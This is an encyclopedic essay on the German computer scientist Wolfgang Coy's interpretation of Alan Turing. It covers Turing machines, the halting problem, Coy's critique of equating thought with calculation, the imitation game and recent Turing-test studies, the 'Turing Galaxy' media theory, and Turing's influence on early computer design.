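# Wolfgang Coy on Alan Turing and the history of computing

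## Wolfgang Coy and Turing's model of computation

Wolfgang Coy (born 1947) is a German computer scientist who has spent much of his career on the history and theory of computer science. Central to that work is Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician whose 1936 paper founded the theory of computation. Coy treats Turing's model of calculation as the pattern for every modern computer, and he coined the name "Turing Galaxy" for the age of networked computers. He also disputes the idea, which he finds in Turing, that thinking is a form of calculation.

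Coy studied electrical engineering, mathematics and philosophy at the Technische Hochschule Darmstadt and took his doctorate in 1975 with a dissertation on the complexity of hardware tests. According to FIfF's *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018), he worked mainly on theoretical computer science until he went to the University of Bremen in 1979. There he helped build up the degree in Informatik (computer science), with a compulsory course on computing and society. In 1996 he moved to Humboldt University in Berlin, where he held the chair of "Informatik in education and society" until he retired in 2013.

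FIfF is the German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. In *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?* (2018), Coy recalls that it began in 1984, after the board of the main German computing society declared ethical questions outside its remit during the dispute over new nuclear missiles in Europe. Coy sits on FIfF's advisory board, and the association gave him its Weizenbaum Medal in 2018. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a friend and former Bremen colleague, wrote the laudatio, so it is more reliable for dates than for its assessment of Coy.

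Coy's remarks on Turing lie scattered across texts for different occasions. The main ones, with some related work, are:

- *Industrieroboter* (1985), a book on industrial robots. FIfF singles out its third part, an attack on plans to build thinking machines.
- "Automat – Werkzeug – Medium" (1995), an article on how the computer changed from a calculating automaton into a networked medium.
- Coy's *Weder vollständig noch widerspruchsfrei* (2018), "Neither complete nor free of contradiction", an essay of 2001 in its reprinted form. Its subject is the teaching of Informatik, and Coy credits Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann with seeing early that computing has a basis in logic.
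- Coy's *Rechnen, Denken, lebenslange Bildung*, "Calculating, thinking, lifelong education", a short essay of 2009 from a volume for Kreowski's sixtieth birthday. It contains his description of Turing's model and his objections to Turing on thought.
- The medal speech of 2018, on how to argue about ethics, with a brief history of logic from Euclid to Turing.

The Turing Galaxy also appears in the titles "Die Turing-Galaxis – Computer als Medien" (1995) and "turing@galaxis.com II" (1997). Both are in the bibliography of the volume in Coy's honour that opens with Booss-Bavnbek's *Zeit und Verstehen* (2012). English quotations from Coy, here and later, are translations.

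### A schoolchild with squared paper

In 2009 Coy explained Turing's model without a machine, using the example of a schoolchild doing sums with pencil, eraser and squared paper. At any moment the child is in one of a few possible "working states". She looks at a single square, which holds a familiar sign from a finite stock, and has an instruction in her head for what to do next. She may replace the sign, move to the neighbouring square on the right or left, or find that the calculation is finished. Coy calls this a plain idea, but one meant to describe all "calculating" completely.

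The child is Coy's addition, but the image has a basis in Turing's 1936 paper, which opens *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland. The word "computer" still meant a person who calculates by rote, and Turing describes such a person writing on paper divided into squares "like a child's arithmetic book". He then removes whatever the calculation doesn't need. The page can shrink to a strip one square high. The stock of signs must be finite, because among infinitely many some would differ too little for anyone to tell them apart, and the same goes for the person's states of mind. The number of squares a person can take in at a glance is also limited, so a reader has to count the digits to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999. Turing first allows the person to see several squares at once and then argues that a machine confined to one square can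 produce the same results.

Turing saw that a critic might object to "state of mind" because it sounds like psychology. He therefore gives a second version, in which the person does one step, writes a note on how to go on, and leaves. Whoever returns to the desk needs only the note and the strip of paper, so a state is only a record of which instructions apply next.

### Adding one stroke

A Turing machine, in today's terms, is a finite table of rules for a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. For each state *q* and symbol *s* that the device reads, the table specifies either what to write, whether to move, and which state comes next, or that the device halts. The media theorist Martin Warnke's *Das Medium in Turings Maschine* gives a complete example of a machine that adds 1 to a number written in strokes. The only symbol is the stroke, printed here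 as 1.

| State | Square in view | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | move right | q1 |
| q1 | 1 | move right | q2 |
| q2 | 1 | move right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | write 1 | q3 |
| q3 | 1 | halt | – |

Suppose the tape holds the number 3 and the machine starts in state q1 on the blank square just left of the number. The symbol □ stands for a blank, and round brackets mark the square the machine is reading.

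| Step | What happens | Tape afterwards | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (□) 1 1 1 □ | q1 |
| 1 | blank: move right | □ (1) 1 1 □ | q1 |
| 2 | stroke: move right | □ 1 (1) 1 □ | q2 |
| 3 | stroke: move right | □ 1 1 (1) □ | q2 |
| 4 | stroke: move right | □ 1 1 1 (□) | q2 |
| 5 | blank: write a stroke | □ 1 1 1 (1) | q3 |
| 6 | stroke: halt | □ 1 1 1 (1) | q3 |

The machine reads a blank square twice, and its state determines what the blank means. A blank in q1 means that the number has not begun yet, and a blank in q2 means that the machine has just passed the last stroke. The state is the machine's only memory apart from the tape, but it is enough for the same five rules to add 1 to a number of any length. From the same starting position, adding 1 to a number with *n* strokes takes *n* + 3 steps.

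### One machine for every table

A machine for adding strokes can do nothing else. Turing then designed the universal machine, which has a fixed table but can do the work of any other machine once it has that machine's table on its tape.

For that he needed a way to write a table as a row of symbols. In his code a state is the letter D followed by some As, a symbol is D followed by some Cs, a blank is a bare D, and R, L or N gives the move (N for none). In the fourth rule above, a machine in q2 that reads a blank writes a stroke, stays put and goes to q3. If the stroke is the first symbol, this rule becomes DAA D DC N DAAA. Turing then replaces the letters with digits, 1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D and 6 for N, which turns the rule into 31133263111. Joined together, a machine's rules make one long row of letters or one very large whole number, its "description number". The code has no sign for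 a halt; a machine stops if no rule applies.

The universal machine's tape holds this description, followed by a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, scanned square, and current state. The universal machine looks up the current state and symbol in the record, searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair, applies the rule to the record, and repeats. This requires a lot of moving back and forth along the tape, but no understanding of what the imitated machine is for. Turing wrote the universal machine's table using abbreviations for recurring operations, and Copeland and Andrés Sicard report that without them it would need nearly 4,000 rules.

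Turing explained in a 1947 lecture that "the complexity of the machine to be imitated is concentrated in the tape". A new task requires new symbols on the tape but no new machine. Present-day computers work the same way, with the program stored in memory as coded instructions. This is the best support for Coy's remark in the medal speech that Turing invented "the model of all modern computers". The remark is right about the structure of computers. Whether the engineers of the 1940s got the idea from Turing is a separate historical question.

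### What the model is meant to capture

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, despite its simplicity, can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. A fixed procedure here means a finite list of instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that yields each result in a finite number of steps. The thesis is also named after Alonzo Church, an American logician who had reached an equivalent definition of calculability by another route.

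Nobody can prove this claim like a theorem, because one half of it is an informal idea. Turing admitted that all arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". His most direct argument is his analysis of the person with the squared paper. He also showed that his definition agrees with Church's, and that his machines can compute large families of familiar numbers, including π and *e*.

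The thesis is mainly useful for negative results. Anyone who accepts it can show that no procedure can do a certain job by proving that no Turing machine can do it, instead of having to survey every procedure that anyone might think of.

In the medal speech, Coy jokingly says that 99.999 per cent of theoretical computer scientists find the concept adequate. The consensus is real, however, and Copeland mentions only "occasional dissenting voices", such as the Hungarian logicians László Kalmár and Rózsa Péter. The consensus is about calculation by rule. Coy distinguishes it from the stronger claim that the brain's activity also reduces to the steps of a Turing machine, which he calls Turing's thesis.

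### Why no procedure can tell whether every machine will halt

Each machine has its own description number, so there are no more machines than whole numbers. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers cannot be computed by any machine. Warnke calls this a "scandal". This counting argument does not give a specific example of a task that machines cannot do. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine will ever stop, given what is on its tape.

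For some machines it is easy to tell whether they will halt. The adding machine stops whenever it starts to the left of a row of strokes. On an empty tape it never stops, because in q1 it keeps moving right from one blank to the next. Watching a machine run does not settle the question in general, since one that has not stopped after a year may still stop later. Some cases are as hard as settling a mathematical conjecture, because a machine that checks the whole numbers one by one for a counterexample will halt only if the conjecture is false.

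The proof that no single procedure covers every case is short. In the form given by Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a procedure D that, for any program and any input, correctly outputs "yes" if the program halts on that input and "no" if it does not.
2. Use D to build a program *q*. Given the text of a program *p*, *q* first runs D to find out whether *p* halts with its own text as input. If the output is "yes", *q* goes into an endless loop. If it is "no", *q* halts at once.
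3. Now run *q* on its own text. If D's output is "yes, *q* halts", then *q* loops for ever. If the output is "no", *q* halts.

D is wrong in both cases, so there is no such procedure. Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions like this undecidable.

Coy writes that the question whether a machine of this kind ever finishes is undecidable, "as we know thanks to Alan Turing". His use of the singular could mislead, because the theorem concerns all cases together, and single cases may be decidable, as the adding machine shows. The credit to Turing also needs qualifying. Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor the word "halt" appears in the 1936 paper. Turing's machines are meant to print the endless digits of a number, and he calls a machine that prints only finitely many "circular" and counts it as a failure, so the child in Coy's picture who reaches the end of her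 sum would have failed by the terms of 1936.

Turing proved that no machine can sort the circular machines from the rest. If one could, he argued, it could be used to build a machine that goes through the description numbers in order, picks out the non-circular machines, and copies the first digit produced by the first, the second digit produced by the second, and so on. Eventually this machine would reach its own number. It would then have to copy a digit it had not yet worked out, and it would be stuck forever. Turing went on to prove that no machine can determine for every machine whether it will ever print a given symbol. He used this second result to answer a question posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, showing that no general procedure can decide which formulas of logic are provable.

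The printing problem is equivalent to the halting problem. If a machine prints a special symbol just before it halts, asking whether it halts is the same as asking whether it prints that symbol. The familiar halting argument appeared in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis's 1958 book put the name into print. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, and on that reading Coy's "thanks to" is acceptable.

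### Where the "paper machine" comes from

Coy writes, as part of his account of the 1936 model, that Turing calls the "well-behaved calculating schoolchild" a paper machine, but the term appears to come from Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", where it means a person who follows written rules with paper, pencil and eraser. It does not occur in the sections of the 1936 paper that define the machines and defend the definition, where Turing uses the terms "computing machines" and "automatic machines". "Turing machine" is not his term either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* traces it to a 1937 review by Church. Warnke, who edited two books with Coy, also calls the 1936 device a *Papiermaschine*.

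Coy is right that Turing started from a human being at work. In 1936, Turing imagined a machine doing a clerk's job to ask which numbers a clerk could calculate. In 1948, in a report on whether machines could be intelligent, he reversed the comparison and had a person stand in for a machine. Coy's schoolchild example combines the two comparisons. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes the step from calculating to thinking look shorter than it was for Turing, who took twelve years to make it.

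## How Coy reads Turing on machine thinking

In the 2009 essay the step from calculating to thinking takes less than a page. Coy begins with Turing's background. As a mathematician of the 1930s, Turing knew science mainly through formal logic, and logicians were then busy with Hilbert's demand that systems of axioms be complete, consistent and decidable. As a boy he had loved *Natural Wonders Every Child Should Know*, a book that in Coy's view reduced all the natural sciences to mechanics. Against this background, Coy writes, it becomes clear that Turing held two beliefs:

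- Formal, symbolic inference covers all thinking, so with a suitable program the paper machine could carry thinking out as a calculation.
- The brain has a finite molecular structure, so finite calculi (systems with a limited stock of signs and rules) are enough to describe all inference.

Together they lead from thought to inference, and from inference to the Turing machine. As evidence, Coy quotes Turing's remark that "the human memory is necessarily limited". He admits that Turing is "somewhat vague" here and turns to the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose thought Turing probably regarded all physical action, including the brain's, as "always reducible to some kind of Turing-machine action". Coy finds this apt. He adds that Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, calls this idea Turing's thesis to distinguish it from the Church–Turing thesis about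 calculation by rule.

Coy also sees a philosophical model for Turing in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, in which everything that language can state breaks down into elementary statements joined by logic. He thinks Turing follows this programme without mentioning it, and without the doubts that later tormented Wittgenstein. Coy had already drawn the parallel in a 1994 report, which the media researcher Volker Grassmuck quotes in English in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to the Turing Galaxy*. In that report, the early Wittgenstein's "sayable" corresponds to Turing's "thinkable", which a program can capture.

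The parallel between Wittgenstein and Turing is one of form, and the only link Coy offers is Cambridge. They also set different limits. Coy opens his essay with Wittgenstein's remark that the problems of life would remain untouched even if science had answered all its questions. Turing drew a line between physical and intellectual abilities, and he was happy to imagine a machine discussing sonnets.

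Coy's bibliography also lists his earlier essay "Reduziertes Denken" ("Reduced thinking", 1993), subtitled "Informatik in the tradition of the formalist research programme".

### From limited memory to the whole mind

The remark about memory can't support a theory of mind. It comes from the first section of the 1936 paper, where Turing defines computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". He promises to justify the definition properly later and for now cites only limited memory. He is talking about a person working out digits, and he mentions neither molecules nor inference in general. Limited memory implies that a person following rules can keep only so many in mind, but not that people follow rules whenever they think.

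Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, likewise finds no reference to imagination or initiative in the "states of mind" Turing described in 1936, which belong to someone carrying out a definite method. Two years later, in his doctoral work at Princeton, Turing discussed the "intuition" by which mathematicians see that a statement is true although their formal system cannot prove it. He apparently left open whether this intuition goes beyond what a Turing machine can do.

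Hodges thinks that Turing extended computability to all thinking only in about 1941. Turing was then breaking German naval codes at Bletchley Park, where mechanical methods were beating human guesswork, and he had begun to talk with colleagues about machines that play chess. Hodges infers the date from these circumstances, since Turing wrote very little about how his ideas developed. In his 1983 biography, Hodges had dated the change to 1936. Coy lists no other work by Hodges, and he lists this one in German translation. Coy's use of a sentence from 1936 as evidence for the later theory fits the 1936 date, which Hodges has since abandoned.

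Penrose's gloss is better evidence, though he offers it only as likely. Hodges (2000) speaks of the "Turing thesis" in his talk *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*. He thinks Penrose's gloss goes "a little further" than what Turing wrote about the nervous system in 1950, but agrees that Turing's argument depends on it.

But Penrose is writing about physics. A machine could calculate what a brain will do without the brain drawing inferences, just as a computer can forecast the weather without the weather reasoning. The gloss therefore supports a claim about what machines can simulate, but not Coy's claim that Turing equated thinking with inference. Penrose states the thesis in order to reject it, because he believes the brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can reproduce.

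### Mistakes, learning and chance

Turing (1950) made his public case for machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an article in a philosophy journal. Coy quotes the end of the article but leaves out much of the earlier argument, including some points that count against his reading.

Turing discusses the objection that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might show both at once. Turing agrees that complete "rules of conduct" seem impossible, but answers that people may still be subject to "laws of behaviour", meaning laws of nature such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Such a law applies to people whether or not they know it or reason from it, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that all thinking is formal inference.

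Turing also writes that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", which is a machine that jumps from one separate state to the next, as a Turing machine does. A small difference in the size of a nerve impulse may have large effects. He claims only that a digital computer could imitate such a system well enough to fool a questioner. His example is the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for the value of π could pass for one by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. So his 1950 argument doesn't require the brain to have a finite number of states. Coy still has some support, because Hodges also says the post-war Turing pictured the brain as a finite discrete-state machine.

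Coy also leaves out the objection from Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Critics concluded that humans can do something no machine can, because they can see that some of these statements are true. Turing restates the problem in terms of machines that answer yes-or-no questions. For each such machine, there is a question about a related machine that it will get wrong or never answer. He replies that nobody has shown that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He adds that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has not outdone all machines.

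In 1947 Turing argued that mathematicians make mistakes, so a machine meant to match them must be allowed to make mistakes too. He called this "fair play" for machines. Hodges believes the imitation game grew out of this argument.

The final part of the article is about learning. Turing estimated that a program for the game might need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years. He suggested building a simple "child machine" instead and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often not know what was happening inside the machine. Turing wrote that intelligent behaviour is presumably a slight "departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation".

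Turing also recommended including a random element in a learning machine, because learning is a kind of search. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can try 51, 52 and so on, or draw numbers at random until 81 turns up.

None of this requires more than a Turing machine. The child machine is a program on an ordinary digital computer, and Turing notes that the digits of π could replace the dice. One version of the child machine even has a "complete system of logical inference" built in, which is close to what Coy describes. Coy is right that Turing thought a computer could reproduce thinking, but he goes too far in attributing to Turing the belief that thinking *is* formal inference, which is narrower and much easier to attack.

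Turing's confidence also varied. Hodges recounts that in a 1951 radio talk, Turing added the condition that a computer can imitate the brain only if calculation can in principle predict what the brain will do. Turing noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible. In his last published paper, in 1954, Turing concluded from Gödel's theorem that interpreting axioms takes "common sense", and this time he did not claim that a machine could have it.

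### The imitation game

Turing begins the 1950 article with the question "Can machines think?" but replaces it with a game. He reasons that if ordinary usage settled what "machine" and "think" mean, an opinion poll could answer the question, an idea he finds absurd.

The game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with them. The interrogator must work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asks instead whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the article a man plays the part of the woman. Copeland concludes in his introduction to the text, from this and other passages, that the machine has to pass for a human being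 of either sex.

Copeland also stresses that Turing offers a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Winning the game would be evidence that a machine thinks, but Turing accepts that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose, so losing would not prove that it can't think.

Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. People have often mistaken this forecast for a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of one event used it to declare that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Turing was more cautious in 1952, when he thought success was at least a hundred years away. He had also predicted that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking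 "without expecting to be contradicted", but Coy still disputed such talk in 2009.

Coy describes the imitation game in one sentence, as "a contest between human and machine" to test how well "intelligent programs" perform. This fits the end of Turing's article, where he hopes that machines will "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". But Coy leaves out the interrogator, whose mistakes are the test's only measure. He also doesn't mention that Turing had replaced the question of whether machines can think with the game, yet a few lines later he faults AI researchers for not answering that question.

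### From Dartmouth to swarms

Coy then turns to the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky announced a research programme for "artificial intelligence". He writes that they carried on from Turing with "similar unconcern". In his view, the programme's philosophical speculation has yielded little, and its guiding idea has changed every decade, from the Turing test to chess, then language, robots and swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together). He says none of this has really brought anyone closer to the question of whether a machine can think.

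The link from Turing to Dartmouth is less direct than that. In the same year, McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon published an objection to Turing's test. They imagined a machine with a huge but finite table that held a suitable reply for every possible conversation. The machine would win the game by looking up its replies, which they argued nobody would call thinking. Copeland answers that no such table could exist, and that the objection works only against a definition of thinking, which Turing never gave. Whoever is right, McCarthy, one of the two people Coy treats as Turing's heirs, had rejected the test as a definition before the decades of changing tasks began.

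Most of the items on Coy's list were already in Turing's article. Coy quotes the passage in which Turing suggests two starting points, chess and a machine with good sense organs that learns English, and recommends trying both. The order in which researchers pursued them came later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's complaint that researchers "all but ignored" the sensory approach for a long time supports Coy's account.

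The evidence available in 2009 also supported Coy. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges. Coy's earlier paper *Defining Discipline* listed artificial intelligence with the paperless office among projects of complete automation, most of which people by then saw as "dreams of the past".

### The game since 2025

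In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that a language model had won the three-player game. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator used a split screen to question a person and an AI system at the same time, knowing that one of them was a machine. The conversations lasted five minutes, which a later replication extended to fifteen.

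Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing never set a time limit for the game and that he asked for a comparison with the game between a man and a woman. They played both versions without a time limit. The "persona" in the table is an instruction to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Experiment | Who imitates | Time limit | Games | Interrogator right |
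|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, online recruits | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 147 | 24% |
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 107 | 31% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 396 for all models | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 37 | 97% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | a man, as a woman | none | 37 | 43% |

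A figure below 50 per cent means interrogators mistook the machine for the human more often than they identified the human correctly. GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing's forecast required. It also did better than the men in the last row, who are the closest match to Turing's actual standard, although the comparison is rough because the players and conditions differed.

The only heavy defeat is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4-Turbo is an older model and was instructed to write formally and in no more than two sentences. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes, but in their games the length of the conversation had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) adds a test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder for a language model. Judges ended up right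 in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

Machines now do well in Turing's game, at least over five to fifteen minutes, so Coy's charge no longer holds for the question Turing substituted for the old one. We can conclude much less from these results about the question Coy quotes. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not keep interrogators' accuracy below 50 per cent in both groups. Adding a few lines of instruction to the same model changed the outcome, so the game partly measures how well a model plays a character.

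Mathematics is a better test of machines in what Turing called purely intellectual fields. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A computer can check versions of all these proofs line by line.

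After these results, it is no longer accurate to call the Dartmouth programme barren or to describe the field as drifting from one task to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both did well in Jones and Bergen's games, and the company's models also found proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades. But Coy's complaint was philosophical, and much of it still stands. A formal proof is inference by definition, so finding one is little evidence about whether the rest of thinking is inference too. The proofs also don't answer the objection from Gödel's theorem, which concerns truths that a given formal system cannot prove. Coy's main example of thinking that isn't calculation is judgement, the weighing of a particular case, and no proof checker exists for that.

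## Coy's history of the computer and of German computer science

In the 1990s Coy proposed seeing the computer as a medium that people use to write, store and exchange things, as they use books or television. He left aside the question of whether computers think. He called the age of this medium the Turing Galaxy. He also wrote a critical history of Informatik, in which he complained, among other things, that the discipline had no concept of a medium.

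### Naming an age after Turing

The name is modelled on *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) by the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who argued that printing with movable type had reshaped European society. Grassmuck, who later worked with Coy on research projects about digital media, summarizes the effects of printing as running from the Reformation to modern science, mass education and capitalism. He also traces how Coy arrived at a computer-age counterpart.

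Coy's first step was a 1987 essay on word processing, in which he asked whether a "Post-Gutenbergian Era" had begun. He saw the computer as a device for writing, since people still read the results on paper. He thought writers who feared for the book were wrong to blame the computer, because the real threat to text came from film, radio, television and records. Ten years later he was less worried about those media too, remarking in *Bildschirmmedium Internet* (Coy, 1997) that television had endangered the Gutenberg Galaxy "at least in the sixties". Most of what word processors did in 1987, such as sorting, checking spelling and laying out pages, still served print. The exception was non-linear reading, in which the reader jumps between pieces of text. Coy ended the 1987 essay by asking whether the "electronic footnote" might be the start of the new era. Three years later Tim Berners-Lee built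 the first web server, and the clickable link became the normal way to read on a screen.

Coy first used the new name in spring 1993, in a Hamburg lecture called "The Turing Galaxy. Computer as Medium". The University of Bremen published the text with two others in July 1994. The lecture was well timed, because the web began to spread widely in 1993, but Coy's main evidence was the personal computer. Manufacturers had built more than 100 million of them in the 1980s, and he argued that these machines had started a media revolution that the mainframes of large companies and administrations could never have started.

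In 1995 Coy wrote the introduction to a new German edition of McLuhan's book and tied the ages of print and the computer more closely together. He argued that writing is already "digital" in a sense because it consists of separate signs, and that the printer's grid of letters already implied the Turing Galaxy. The Gutenberg Galaxy, he wrote, "expands to the Turing Galaxy". But in the same text he also wrote that computer culture was replacing the culture of writing. The Danish scholar Niels Ole Finnemann objected in 1999 to all talk of replacement and described the relation between print and computer as "co-evolution and integration". Coy's word "expands" fits this description better than his claim about replacement.

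The line from print to computer is open to another objection. In *Das Medium als Werkzeug*, Hillgärtner (2008) draws on the sociologist Bettina Heintz, who traces Turing's machine to the assembly line and twentieth-century industrial production. He uses her work against the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who had derived the computer from the alphabet, but the objection also applies to Coy's introduction. Turing's model combines a finite stock of separate signs with a worker who follows rules without having to understand them, and printing supplies only the signs.

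### From a definition to a universal medium

The central argument of the 1994 report has four steps:

1. Turing answers a question that looks marginal, namely what a computable function, or algorithm, is.
2. Von Neumann's computer design turns this definition into a working machine.
3. Any action that someone can describe as an algorithm becomes an action that a machine can carry out.
4. Once such machines are linked to one another, they absorb the older media.

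The third step separates the computer from the book. A book can contain the five rules for adding a stroke to a row of strokes, but somebody has to read and follow them. In a computer, describing the process is enough to make it happen. Coy thought this power appeared first in text processing and then in robots, where programs turn sensor readings into movements. He thought networks would finally extend it to anything people can think and store in a medium.

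Coy's *The Contest of Faculties*, written in English in 2004, gives the technical reason for the fourth step, which is that computers can store, process and distribute all media as binary numbers. A computer handles a letter, a photograph and a song all as rows of digits. This also lets one medium take over the abilities of another, so people can search a recorded speech like a text or put a film inside an article.

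These steps depend on more than Turing's work. His 1936 paper has no method for turning sound or pictures into digits, and it does not deal with speed, the price of memory, or connections between machines. It does support the narrower claim that once a picture or a song is in digits, a single machine can apply to it any procedure that someone can write down as rules.

Warnke bases the idea of the computer as a medium on a different part of Turing's work. He stresses that every real computer has the limits of the Turing machine, so a computer that only calculates cannot get beyond what is computable. As Grassmuck summarises the argument, the machine becomes a medium when it takes in something from outside that no procedure has produced, and Turing's child machine with its human teachers is an early example. Warnke's argument suits Coy's conclusion better than Coy's own derivation does, because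 people who message each other over a network keep supplying it with material that no program produced.

Coy may not have needed the derivation much. Grassmuck points out that "Turing Galaxy" appears in the title of the central essay but is otherwise mentioned only in passing, and that neither Turing's life nor his discoveries are its main subject. Coy mainly wanted to replace one picture of the computer with another.

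### Automaton or medium

Coy opposed the picture of the computer as an automaton, a machine that takes an input, runs by itself and delivers a result. He thought that anyone who sees computers this way will end up pursuing artificial intelligence, since the obvious next goal is a machine that also does the thinking. A medium, by contrast, stands between people and so draws attention to their relations with each other.

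Coy traced the computer as a medium to Vannevar Bush, Doug Engelbart, Ted Nelson and Alan Kay, American engineers and writers who wanted machines that would help people work with knowledge. He also drew a political contrast between mainframes and the PC. He called mainframes "coagulated control instruments" of factory-style labour, with military origins that still showed in their organisation, whereas the PC put programs on people's own desks. In 1996 he adopted the philosopher Helmut Spinner's term "knowledge order" for the rules on who may use, see and profit from information, including copyright, patents, press law, censorship and access to public libraries. Coy argued that digital networks called the existing national rules into question.

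Coy dated the actual history of the computer as a medium from the Apple Macintosh of January 1984, because it was fairly cheap and many people accepted it. Grassmuck attributes this to "a charming idiosyncrasy", as Coy was a keen Mac user. The IBM PC had been on sale since August 1981, and Apple had taken much of its technology from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The date also fits badly with Coy's own definition of a medium as something that organises relations between people. By that definition, a better starting point would be time-sharing, a technique of the early 1960s that let several people use one large computer at once. Hillgärtner notes that its users soon began to write programs with other users in mind.

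Hillgärtner also doubts that anyone can separate machine, tool and medium in a computer. One of his examples is the Unix command *rm*, short for "remove". It feels like a tool for destroying a file, but it only deletes the reference to the file, and the data stay on the disk until other data overwrite them. The user handles an image of a tool, which a machine produces, so the medium is already there in a line of typed text. Hillgärtner refers here to Coy's own article "Automat – Werkzeug – Medium", which describes a "semiotic doubling" of the tool, so Coy evidently knew that the categories overlap. Coy's contrast works better as a distinction between two aims, replacing people and connecting them, than between two kinds of machine.

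A harsher criticism came from within Coy's own circle. He had helped to start HyperKult, a series of workshops on the computer as a medium that ended with its twenty-fifth meeting in 2015. In the reader for that meeting, *Shutdown* (2015), Hans Dieter Hellige of the University of Bremen looks back on the whole debate. He thinks it broke away from earlier research on computers at work and neglected social and economic conditions, and that the theory of the Turing Galaxy moved it even further from real media. After 2000 a few companies came to dominate the network through cloud computing and data analysis, and Hellige sees a closed "Google-facebook-Galaxis" replacing the open one.

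The charge is only partly fair to Coy. In 1994 he wondered whether the "global village" would turn into an electronic fortress for the better-off two thirds of society, and in 1996 he warned of privacy violations. But these worries don't follow from the model he named the age after. A universal machine can run an open network or a closed platform equally well, so a theory built on it can't explain why one of them became dominant.

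### What the first computers owed to Turing

The second step of Coy's argument includes his 1994 claim that the von Neumann architecture "reproduces the Turing Machine". This suggests that von Neumann worked from Turing's idea, but historians disagree about whether he did.

The architecture comes from the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", an unfinished 1945 typescript with von Neumann's name on it. EDVAC was to succeed ENIAC, an electronic computer whose operators had to rewire it for each new program. EDVAC would instead hold its program in the same memory as its data. Haigh (2014) writes in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* that historians agree this document inspired the first wave of modern computers. Turing read it before he designed his own computer, the ACE.

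Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing*, nevertheless credits Turing with the fundamental idea and von Neumann with explaining how to put it into electronic form. In his 1947 lecture, Turing himself called digital computers "practical versions of the universal machine", which shows how he understood his work but not where von Neumann got his design.

Haigh asks what would have been different about the "First Draft" if Turing had never written his paper. He answers that nothing would, except perhaps the notation for circuits, which von Neumann borrowed from researchers who had cited Turing. Haigh accepts that von Neumann knew the paper, but he finds the two designs far apart:

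| | Turing's universal machine (1936) | EDVAC design (1945) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to show the limits of mathematical proof | to guide a team that had a contract to build a computer |
| Memory | a tape, read one square at a time | numbered cells that the machine can address |
| Instructions | a coded table of states and symbols | an operation code followed by an address or other details |
| Changes to its own program | none described | allowed for addresses, forbidden for operations |

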